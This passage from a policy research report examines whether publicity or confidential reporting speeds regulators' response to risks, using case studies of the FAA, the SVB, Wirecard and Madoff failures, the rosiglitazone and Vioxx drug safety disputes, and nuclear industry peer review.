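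Some pilots also misunderstood the risk. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the published heights kept them clear of airliners, although the FAA had not designed the routes to do that. Two of four airline pilots interviewed did not know the helicopter routes existed. The routes were on a published helicopter chart but not on the charts airline pilots used for landing.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. It removed the dangerous section of the route on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB. It could evidently have acted quickly before the crash if it had decided to. The case is only partly comparable with bank supervision because the FAA ran the airspace it was supposed to oversee, and no independent supervisor could order it to move the route.

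Publicity has not ended the delays. In September 2026 the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, according to *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026). One dispute was over requiring aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots where other aircraft are, which the NTSB had recommended before the crash. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported that some changes had followed the crash but that aircraft were still coming too close together. In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight, according to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026).

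### Which delays publicity could shorten

Publicity has the clearest potential to shorten the delay in noticing a risk, provided that outsiders can understand the data. The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters and publish a database of where they happen. Before 2025, airlines and pilots' unions could have used such a database to find a cluster that the FAA had overlooked. But publication helps most when the information reaches people with a reason to use it. Although the helicopter chart was already public, it did not reach many of the pilots at risk.

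NASA's system publishes hazards without identifying the people who report them, which preserves much of the incentive to be candid. This would be harder in banking, because a detailed description of a large bank's weakness might identify the bank even without its name.

Publicity has a less certain effect on the time supervisors take to decide. US bank supervisors seem to have acted somewhat sooner after Congress made them publish enforcement orders in 1989, but the FDA still takes years to decide what to do about many signals that are already public. A supervisor that lacks evidence may need to commission a study, which publicity does not speed up. If the supervisor has the evidence but is hesitating, a deadline for explaining its inaction might help. Since August 2023 the FDIC has required examiners to justify in writing any decision not to escalate a serious finding that a bank has not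 corrected by the next examination. These explanations go to FDIC managers, so they put no public pressure on the agency.

At the enforcement stage, publicity works best when a firm can fix the problem and wants to avoid exposure, as is true of most software makers that receive Project Zero's reports. It is a poor substitute for legal power, as the NTSB's continuing dispute with the FAA illustrates. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) argues that more openness about supervisors' warnings would create urgency, noting that Silicon Valley Bank had more than 30. But publishing those warnings might also have led nervous depositors to start a run on the bank.

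It would be safer for each supervisor to publish the number, severity and age of its open findings without naming the banks. Congress could then press a slow supervisor to act without alarming any bank's depositors, although this would put little pressure on a bank that was ignoring its examiner. The FDIC could not have published complete figures in 2024, because staff had to compile many of its recommendations by hand from examiners' spreadsheets.

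## Inquiries into bank failures and financial frauds

Official inquiries can show what supervisors were thinking, because investigators read the files and question the examiners. Audits can measure how long supervisors take to act, but they rarely explain the supervisors' thinking. A supervisor may fail to act because it lacks the evidence (knowledge), misreads it (competence), has no authority to intervene (power) or has the authority but holds back (will). Publicity is more likely to correct some of these failures than others.

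### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Depositors therefore had reason to withdraw most of the money at the first sign of trouble.

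Examiners had recorded many of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings on the bank's liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued three more, on the board, risk management and internal audit. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023.

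The supervisory failure at SVB was partly one of competence. The subjects of the examiners' findings are more revealing than their number. Of the 31 findings that the Federal Reserve listed, 13 concern computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerns interest-rate risk. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in three successive annual examinations, but did not issue a finding until November 2022. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that supervisors concentrated on governance and compliance at the expense of the bank's financial soundness. The inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked much harder at how rising rates would affect the bonds.

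Even where examiners understood the problem, they were slow to escalate it. In autumn 2021 a new supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient but decided it lacked the evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. Until then, the bank had the highest possible grade for liquidity, although examiners had found basic faults in its liquidity management nine months earlier.

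The downgrade created a presumption that supervisors would impose a memorandum of understanding, a non-public agreement that normally precedes a formal order. Drafting took more than seven months, partly because several offices had to agree on the text and partly because officials wondered whether the next examinations would give them more to include. The last draft of the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

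Supervisors had the power to act. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which violated a federal regulation. The Federal Reserve's review says supervisors should have demanded immediate correction, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

Investigators disagree about why supervisors hesitated. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that, after a 2018 policy change, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

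A newer review, by the consulting firm Starling, rejects part of that explanation. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's initial finding that staff knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, but thought doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting wrongly. Starling did not blame the 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size. Senators had already questioned the firm's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), citing its connections to Randal Quarles, the official who oversaw the relaxation. Starling's second report, released on 30 November, describes recurring problems that were not confined to particular officials or policies, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The two reviews disagree mainly about what made examiners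 cautious, but both found that this caution delayed action on weaknesses examiners had already identified.

Internal oversight did not correct this. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2018 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the team responsible for SVB. Some of these staff had also taken part in the decisions. Outsiders could not see any of this until the bank had failed and the Federal Reserve published its files.

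### The run on SVB

The run began after SVB announced steps to repair its finances on 8 March 2023, which set off the withdrawals. It had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed it. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. The government protected all of SVB's depositors, and by May 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

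The Federal Reserve said in its 2023 review that social media had fuelled the withdrawals. But an analysis for Starling found that 96% of the posts about the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable. If so, word of mouth among a close-knit group of investors and their companies may have been enough to cause the run.

Publishing the examiners' concerns might have helped early on, but it became riskier with each month of inaction. In November 2021 interest rates were near zero and deposits were still growing, so SVB could probably have raised capital and sold bonds without large losses. A year later, a confidential memo recorded that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion during 2022. Publishing the same concerns then might have brought the run forward.

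Publishing the grades alone might have done harm, because until August 2022 depositors would have read that SVB's liquidity was "strong". Some of the important information was already public, although CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the market learned about the bank's health only days before the collapse. SVB's public accounts for September 2022 showed unrealised losses of about $16 billion on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity, roughly as much as its entire capital. A few analysts and short sellers noticed, but most depositors did not.

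According to the same post, disclosure worked at Deutsche Bank, where an insider's attempt to alert investors to US regulators' private criticisms led the bank to raise $11.5 billion in 2014. But Deutsche Bank announced the share sale in May, and the press didn't report the criticisms until 22 July, so the press report can't have caused the sale. The post's other example, a leaked list of supervisors' concerns about seven regional US banks, is more useful. No run followed the leak, although Mehran and Spatt had not checked whether the banks' share prices fell.

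### Wirecard

Public warnings about Wirecard, a German payments company, came years before any effective official action. The company reported large profits from partner firms that supposedly processed card payments for it in Asia and the Middle East, but much of this business did not exist. In September 2018, Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

The *Financial Times* began raising questions about Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In January 2019 the newspaper used documents from an insider to report suspected forgery at the company's Singapore office. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, treated the reports mainly as possible evidence of market manipulation. On 18 February it banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, so the ban stopped sceptics from placing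 new bets against the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

BaFin had some grounds for its suspicion. Short sellers profit from alarming stories, and German courts had convicted people of offences connected with trading in Wirecard shares after an earlier attack on the company in 2008. But a short seller's motive does not settle whether the accounts are false, and BaFin investigated the critics more vigorously than their claims.

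BaFin also had limited power. It supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary directly but classed the parent as a technology company. Under German law, a private body called the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel had to examine suspicious accounts first, and it could not compel a company to cooperate. In February 2019, BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts, and the panel had not finished when the company failed 16 months later.

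The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national market regulators, reviewed the case in November 2020. It found that BaFin and the panel had misunderstood each other's roles, and that strict confidentiality rules might have kept them from sharing relevant information. Such rules can therefore weaken supervision even when all the official bodies involved are willing to help.

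The fraud began to unravel after the *Financial Times* published internal Wirecard spreadsheets in October 2019. Reporters tried to contact the customers listed in them and found that many had never heard of Wirecard or had gone out of business. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify about €1 billion of cash or most of the profits from the partner firms.

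The regular auditor, EY, had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. In June 2020 it refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash that Wirecard said it held in the Philippines. The two banks named in the documents for this cash said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

Publicity eventually worked, but only because it led people with access to the books to ask for proof. Reporters who could show that customers were missing had no power to make a bank confirm a balance. The delay was costly because in 2019, after the reports from Singapore, Wirecard raised about €1.4 billion from two bond issues.

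### Madoff

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received detailed private warnings about Bernard Madoff and had all the legal power it needed to act on them. Madoff was a respected New York stockbroker who also managed money for wealthy families, charities and investment funds. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, while claiming to buy shares in large companies and protect them with options, contracts that limit losses if prices fall.

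Harry Markopolos, a Boston analyst whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's returns, concluded that nobody could. He first wrote to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and tried again in 2001 and 2005. His 2005 submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 warning signs. One fund that invested with Madoff had reported only seven losing months in 14 and a half years. Markopolos also pointed out that too few of the relevant options existed to protect as much money as Madoff managed, a claim anyone with market data could check without access to Madoff's books.

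The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, explained in a 2009 report why these warnings did not lead the agency to uncover the fraud. The Boston office did not pass on the first submission. It sent the second to New York, where an official decided within a day not to investigate. The third led to an investigation, but the staff who carried it out had little experience of Ponzi schemes, doubted Markopolos' motives and thought Madoff too eminent to be a fraudster. They caught Madoff giving inconsistent answers but did not follow up.

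Madoff gave the investigators his account number at the central depository, which holds shares on behalf of brokers, but they never checked it. He later told Kotz that he had expected them to check and had thought he would be caught. The SEC's main action before closing the case in January 2008 was to require Madoff to register as an investment adviser.

Kotz found no evidence that bribery or improper influence had protected Madoff. The main problem was incompetence, including poor coordination. In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff's firm without knowing about each other's work, until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted.

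Secrecy made these mistakes worse. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm, and they could not know how little the examiners had checked. A confidential inspection that misses fraud can therefore be more dangerous than no inspection, because the firm can present it as approval.

Public warnings also failed to prompt timely action. In May 2001, the trade publication *MARHedge* and the magazine *Barron's* both questioned how Madoff earned such steady returns, but the SEC did not follow up and investors kept sending money. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when the financial crisis led investors to ask for about $7 billion that Madoff did not have. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. Nearly $20 billion that investors had put in was gone.

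### A private rescue in Manchester

Private action has sometimes worked, although the evidence can take decades to come out. Richard Sayers used the Bank of England's files for his official history, *The Bank of England 1891–1944* (1976), which describes the rescue of Williams Deacon's Bank. This Manchester bank had lent heavily to Lancashire cotton mills during the boom after the First World War. By the late 1920s many of the mills could not repay.

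The Bank of England had no legal power to supervise other banks, but its governor, Montagu Norman, had considerable influence and feared that a failure would spread to other banks in the region. He arranged for the Royal Bank of Scotland to take over Williams Deacon's in 1930. To make the deal attractive, the Bank of England bore much of the loss on the bad loans and sold the Royal Bank one of its own London branches. The public saw an ordinary merger. Depositors kept their money, and Williams Deacon's traded under its own name for another 40 years. The rescue came in time, the year before a severe banking crisis hit central Europe.

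Norman succeeded without legal authority because he had money to spend and a willing buyer. Persuasion alone would not have repaid the cotton loans. He was also helped by the law at the time, which let British banks conceal losses by drawing on hidden reserves. A listed bank today would find it much harder to keep losses of that size from its shareholders. SVB had to announce its losses and its search for capital together, before it had secured the capital.

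### What publicity could have fixed

| Case | Serious warning reaches officials | Action that stopped or reduced the risk | Public knowledge | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | November 2021 | None before the run | Losses visible in 2022, widely noticed in March 2023 | Will, and some competence |
| Wirecard | January 2019 at the latest | Audits of 2019–20, too late for many investors | Allegations from 2015, proof in 2020 | Competence and power |
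| Madoff | May 2000 | None before the confession | Doubts in May 2001, proof in December 2008 | Competence |
| Williams Deacon's | Late 1920s | Takeover in 1930 | Merger in 1930, rescue much later | None that proved decisive |

None of the three failures happened mainly because nobody had told the supervisor about the problems. More reporting, whether confidential or public, would have added little unless it changed what officials did with the information.

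Publicity has the best chance of correcting a failure of will. If SVB's supervisors had known in November 2021 that they would have to publish a summary of their concerns within a year, they would have had a reason to finish the agreement before then. This fits the evidence that US supervisors intervened more often after the 1989 publication law. But the deadline would have needed to be firm, because by late 2022 officials would have had a good excuse to postpone publication. The Federal Reserve has chosen a private remedy instead. According to Once, examiners must now tell senior supervisors every month about any matter they were unsure whether to act on. That may reduce the fear of being wrong, but outsiders will not know whether the senior supervisors act.

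Publicity is less reliable when the problem is supervisors' incompetence. It lets outside experts point out what officials have missed, but BaFin dismissed such experts as manipulators and the SEC doubted their motives. Publicity also cannot give supervisors legal powers they lack, though a scandal may persuade legislators to do so. In 2021 Germany gave BaFin direct authority to investigate companies' accounts and ended the private panel's role.

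A simpler check, confirming assets directly with whoever supposedly held them, would have exposed the Madoff and Wirecard frauds much sooner. The SEC could have asked the depository what shares Madoff held. Wirecard's auditor could have asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the company's cash in earlier years to confirm the balances. Requiring supervisors and auditors to check large holdings this way would work under either confidential reporting or public disclosure. It would not have prevented SVB's failure, because the bank's bonds were real and its losses were already in its accounts.

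## Inquiries into harmful medicines

Evidence about a medicine is usually harder to check than a bank balance. If a diabetic patient has a heart attack, the cause may be the drug or the diabetes, so a regulator that warns early will sometimes be wrong. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is the most informative case because the FDA had much the same evidence nine months before the public did.

### What the FDA knew about rosiglitazone

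GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone as Avandia. The FDA approved it in May 1999 because it lowers blood sugar. The agency's medical reviewer noticed that it also raised patients' weight and affected their cholesterol, and wanted approval to be conditional on a study of its long-term effects on the heart. The study that the FDA and the company agreed on mainly tested control of blood sugar, and it excluded patients with diagnosed heart disease.

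John Buse, a diabetes specialist, wrote to the FDA in March 2000 to ask for trials in patients at high risk of heart disease, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA's Role in the Evaluation of Avandia's Safety* (2009). By then, Avandia's manufacturer had complained to Buse's superiors and threatened to sue, according to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). The executive who called Buse's university denied trying to intimidate anyone.

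In October 2005 GSK told the FDA that an internal analysis had linked rosiglitazone to myocardial ischaemia (reduced blood flow to the heart, including heart attacks). In August 2006 it submitted an updated analysis of 42 trials with 14,237 patients. Ischaemia occurred in 1.99% of patients on rosiglitazone and 1.51% of the others, or about one extra case for every 200 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the event rates in the two groups, was 1.31 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.70, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no increase to a 70% increase. On 4 August 2006 GSK asked the FDA to add a warning to the label, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Documents Reveal Lengthy Delays on Rosiglitazone (Avandia) MI Risks* (2007).

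The FDA did not discuss the results publicly. Andrew von Eschenbach, who then led the agency, explained why to Congress in June 2007. GSK had also submitted a study of 33,363 patients' insurance records, which showed no increase in risk. FDA scientists also thought GSK had combined the trials badly, by pooling the patients without preserving the comparison within each trial.

Pooling patients from different trials can make a drug look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that in a trial of very ill patients, 200 take a new drug and 100 take an old one, and 10% have heart attacks on either drug. In a second trial, of healthier patients, 100 take the new drug and 200 take the old one, and 1% have heart attacks on either drug. Pooling the trials gives 21 heart attacks among 300 patients on the new drug (7%) and 12 among 300 on the old one (4%). The heart attack rate looks 75% higher on the new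 drug, although the two drugs had the same rate within each trial.

The objection was sound, but the FDA's own statisticians still found a 40% higher risk when they redid the analysis, with an interval of 1.1 to 1.8. In February 2007 an FDA epidemiologist, Kate Gelperin, argued that the drug needed a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, and that GSK's proposed wording was too weak. By late May the FDA had added neither the boxed warning nor GSK's wording.

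Some information was already public. In April 2006 the FDA had added a small study of patients with heart failure to rosiglitazone's label. In that study, 5% of patients on the drug and 2% of those on a placebo had heart attacks. The figures were in one line of a table, and Representative Stephen Lynch told von Eschenbach that he would do the same if he wanted to hide something.

### An analysis built from public summaries

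Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, became concerned in late 2006 after two large trials of rosiglitazone. In one, 15 patients on the drug and 9 on a placebo had heart attacks. In the other, heart attacks were 33% more frequent on rosiglitazone than on the other diabetes drugs. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Nissen looked for more trials to combine with them. GSK offered its patient-level data only if a GSK statistician did the analysis. Nissen refused because he wanted to keep the work independent.

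In April 2007 Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski found a GSK website with summary results from the company's trials, which exposed a possible danger in one of its medicines. As Nissen recalls in *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development*, GSK had to disclose its results under a settlement with New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, who had sued the company for failing to publish unfavourable trials of a different medicine, an antidepressant.

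Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, combined 42 trials, many of them the same as GSK's. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher, but the confidence interval (0.98 to 2.74) was consistent with no effect. They had only summaries of the trials, so they could not tell when each heart attack happened or which patients were most at risk. They also had very few heart attacks to count, because most trials were short and none of the small ones set out to study the heart.

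A peer reviewer who was also a GSK consultant leaked the draft to the company on 3 May, the day after Nissen submitted it. A GSK statistician found no statistical reason to disregard the result. The company's head of research, Moncef Slaoui, told colleagues in an email that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable conclusions. When the article appeared on 21 May, GSK announced that it "strongly disagrees" with it. GSK later rejected the Senate report that published these emails, saying that the Senate staff had picked documents selectively. Even so, the episode gives some support to the argument from candour, since GSK had been more open about the risk with the FDA than with the public.

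### After publication

The FDA issued a safety alert the same day Nissen and Wolski published their analysis. Von Eschenbach told Congress that the agency had already been planning a public meeting of its advisers, so it would probably have said something publicly eventually. But it had held GSK's full analysis for more than nine months, while Nissen and Wolski published within weeks of getting their results.

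Critics thought the publicity was irresponsible. *The Lancet* called for calm, and the FDA worried that patients would stop their treatment and lose control of their blood sugar. One FDA press employee sent reporters an article disparaging Nissen and later received a reprimand. BaFin also attacked the people who raised the alarm about Wirecard, and did so much more harshly.

*Thiazolidinediones* reports that the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk. They also voted 22 to 1 to keep Avandia on the market, according to the FDA. In November the agency added heart attacks to the boxed warning but described the evidence as "inconclusive", Pink Sheet's *Avandia Expands Black Box With Heart Attack Risk Information* reports. Canada restricted the drug's use. Many doctors did not wait for regulators, and by 2009 worldwide sales were less than half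 of their 2006 level.

Publicity also changed the rules. The hearing on Avandia helped the case for the 2007 law that let the FDA order label changes and required the agency to list safety signals. In 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart risk. Those trials later showed, unexpectedly, that some newer drugs protect the heart.

### Whether the restrictions went too far

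In September 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, and the FDA limited it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs. By then GSK had finished RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients that European regulators had requested in 2000 to study the drug's effects on the heart.

| Analysis | Outcome | Relative risk on rosiglitazone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GSK's combined trials, 2006 | Ischaemia | 1.31 (1.01–1.70) |
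| GSK's insurance-records study, 2006 | Hospital treatment for heart attack or blocked arteries | 0.93 (0.80–1.10) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Cardiovascular death | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
| FDA re-analysis, 2007 | Heart attack | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| RECORD, final results | Cardiovascular death or hospital stay | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) |
| RECORD, final results | Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |

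The RECORD figures come from *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, which could have biased the reporting of heart problems. The FDA therefore asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the cases, and Duke confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the FDA said its concern was "considerably reduced" and lifted most of the restrictions, as the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reported. The FDA (2015) ended the last special controls two years later.

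The FDA later judged that its restrictions had been stricter than the evidence required. But it had imposed them more than three years after Nissen and Wolski's article, so they were not a hasty response to publicity. The quick official response in 2007 was an alert that described the evidence as inconsistent and told patients to consult their doctors. Any overreaction that year came from the headlines and from patients or doctors who dropped the drug because of them.

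RECORD also did not prove the drug safe. Its confidence interval for heart attacks runs from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase, which includes the estimates of GSK, the FDA and Nissen. The evidence that the drug increased deaths was weaker from the start. In *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis of the trials, adding RECORD's early results reduced the estimate for cardiovascular deaths from 1.64 to 1.08, while the estimate for heart attacks fell only to 1.35 and remained statistically significant. The paper also cautions that with so few events, the choice of statistical method can change the result substantially.

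GSK later shared patient-level data with outside researchers. *Updating Insights into Rosiglitazone and Cardiovascular Risk through Shared Data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used data on 21,156 patients from 33 trials. *Look at Avandia Data Shows Stronger Link to Heart Problems* (Caffrey, 2020) reports that patients on rosiglitazone had a 33% higher risk of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure and death, most notably heart failure. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* reports that the evidence on heart attacks alone was mixed, and that adding trials with only summary data made the estimate smaller.

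Whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks is therefore still uncertain, and so is how much harm the FDA's silence did. In July 2007 FDA scientists estimated that the drug had caused about 83,000 heart attacks since its launch. The number would be much smaller if the RECORD trial's central estimate is closer to the truth. Either way, patients choosing between diabetes drugs in 2006 would have wanted to know about the possible risk.

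### Rofecoxib

An earlier dispute concerned the heart risks of rofecoxib, a Merck painkiller sold as Vioxx. The main early evidence came from a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, which Merck completed in 2000. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of patients taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because no patients took a placebo.

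Much of this evidence soon became public. The published article left out three heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib that occurred after Merck's cut-off date for counting them, but the FDA included them in material it posted online for a meeting in February 2001. Nissen and two other cardiologists used that material in a critical analysis that August. The FDA could not yet order a label change, and its negotiations with Merck lasted until April 2002. The new label mentioned the heart attacks but did not include a boxed warning about them.

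A second trial, in which Merck tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, settled the question. This time the comparison was with a placebo, and patients on rofecoxib had nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events (relative risk 1.92, interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. *Testimony of Bruce M. Psaty, M.D., Ph.D.* (Psaty, 2007) dates the American crisis of confidence in drug safety to this withdrawal.

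David Graham, an FDA safety scientist who had studied the drug using a health insurer's records, testified to the Senate that November. He estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and said managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. FDA officials disputed his account. Concerns about the drug had been public since 2001, but the company did not withdraw it until it had evidence that it could not explain away.

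### Benfluorex

In France, private warnings about benfluorex accumulated for more than a decade. The drug company Servier sold it as Mediator from 1976 for overweight people with diabetes, but many doctors prescribed it just for weight loss. The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine. It also makes norfenfluramine from fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that manufacturers withdrew in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

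Senior doctors at the French health insurance funds wrote to the medicines agency in 1998 about the chemistry of benfluorex (Mediator) and its use for slimming. In 1999 Georges Chiche, a cardiologist in Marseille, reported damaged heart valves in a patient taking it. The agency kept the drug under review but left it on sale. Servier, the manufacturer, stopped selling it in Spain in 2003, the year Spanish doctors published a similar case.

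Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began to suspect benfluorex in 2007 and searched her hospital's records. Among 27 patients with unexplained leaks in a heart valve, 19 had taken the drug. Among 54 comparison patients, whose leaks had a known cause, three had. After adjusting for other differences, Frachon and her colleagues put the odds ratio at 17, with a very wide confidence interval of 3.5 to 83. Researchers at the main insurance fund then checked the records of about a million diabetic patients. Those who had taken benfluorex were about three times as likely to be admitted to hospital with a leaking valve.

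The agency suspended the drug in November 2009, before most of the French public had heard of the problem. Frachon's evidence had reached the agency largely through official channels, so the suspension was partly a success for private reporting, though a very late one. Publicity followed in 2010, when Frachon published her book and the insurance fund estimated that the drug had killed at least 500 people. Former patients learned from the publicity that they might need a heart examination, and the government responded to it by ordering an inquiry.

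The inspectors concluded in January 2011 that the agency should have withdrawn the drug in 1999. They criticised the agency's habit of waiting for proof of harm and giving the company the benefit of the doubt. Insurance records confirmed the danger, but they had existed for years before anyone at the fund or the agency used them to look for it. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the agency for negligence.

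### The British pill warning of 1995

Publicity can do harm even when the warning is accurate. On 18 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that contraceptive pills containing gestodene or desogestrel carried about twice the blood clot risk of older pills. About 1.5 million British women were taking them. The committee relied on three studies not yet published, and many women heard the news from broadcasters before their doctors received the committee's letter.

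The newer pills doubled the risk of clots from a very low level. The committee estimated about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones. If all 1.5 million women had changed to an older pill, they would have avoided about 225 clots a year, only a few of which would have been fatal. Pregnancy carries a higher risk than either pill, at about 60 per 100,000.

The committee advised women to finish their current packet of contraceptive pills, but many did not. England and Wales had about 26,000 more conceptions in 1996 than in 1995. Abortions rose by about 13,600, or 9%, after falling for five years. This sudden reversal is hard to explain without the warning, though the warning may not account for the whole increase.

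Later studies largely confirmed that the newer pills carried a higher risk, so keeping it secret would have denied women a real choice. The harm came mainly from how women learned of the risk. Doctors needed the figures first, and women needed to hear "15 extra cases in 100,000" as well as "twice the risk".

### A prompt withdrawal

Private reports led to action much faster with temafloxacin, an antibiotic that Abbott launched in the United States in February 1992. By early June the FDA had received about 50 reports of serious reactions, including three deaths. Some patients' red blood cells had broken down, and others had kidney failure or dangerously low blood sugar. Abbott withdrew the drug worldwide that month, without a newspaper campaign or a congressional hearing.

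The reports were persuasive because such reactions are rare and appeared within days of treatment. Doctors could also prescribe other antibiotics, so patients lost little when the drug was withdrawn. But heart attacks are so common among diabetic patients that a doctor who sees one has no particular reason to blame a drug. A regulator could receive thousands of such reports without learning whether the drug had raised the rate. It needs a comparison group to find that out, and the best comparisons are usually in trial data that the manufacturer controls.

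### Raw data and independent readers

| Case | Evidence at the first serious warning | Who had detailed data | Who pressed for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone | Moderate, from many short trials | GSK and the FDA | Nissen and Wolski, using summaries |
| Rofecoxib | Clear difference from naproxen, unclear cause | Merck and the FDA | Outside cardiologists and Graham |
| Benfluorex | A few cases and a known chemical danger | Hospitals and the insurance fund | Frachon, then the fund's researchers |
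| Pills in 1995 | Good on relative risk, small in absolute terms | Academic and industry researchers | The British committee |
| Temafloxacin | Strong, from distinctive reactions | Abbott and the FDA | The FDA and Abbott |

In the first three cases, others pressed harder for action than the organisations with the best data. GSK and Merck had sales to protect, and the FDA had earlier decisions to defend. John Jenkins, who signed the approval of rosiglitazone in 1999, headed the FDA office responsible for new drugs in 2007. Boot and Thakor's model predicts delay in this situation, because acting against a product suggests that the earlier decision was a mistake, but this doesn't show that Jenkins judged the evidence unfairly.

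Nissen and Wolski had no stake in the approval, but they had to work from summaries. Patient-level data would have let them see when each event occurred and check whether the company had classified it correctly. Drug Topics reported that Wallach and colleagues, in a 2020 article, wrote that such data might be necessary to classify all adverse events accurately. Frachon could go further than Nissen because she could read her own patients' records and examine their hearts.

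Outside researchers can be given safety data without an immediate public warning. If GSK had given Nissen the patient-level data in early 2007, or the FDA had asked an independent group to analyse them in August 2006, outsiders could have checked the result before it made the news. GSK could not have chosen the statistician, and the FDA could have prepared advice for doctors during the analysis. The analysts would need the right to publish by a fixed date, whatever they found, so that the review did not become another private delay.

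## Inquiries into nuclear plants and hidden nuclear programmes

Companies can also check the safety of others in their industry. Engineers from US nuclear utilities, for example, inspect one another's plants and keep the results secret. Their record is the best argument for confidential oversight, although that record depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down.

### Secret grades and peer pressure

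The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered whether oil companies should copy the arrangement, reported that about a third of the team are permanent inspectors and the rest are on loan from other utilities. They spend two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review.

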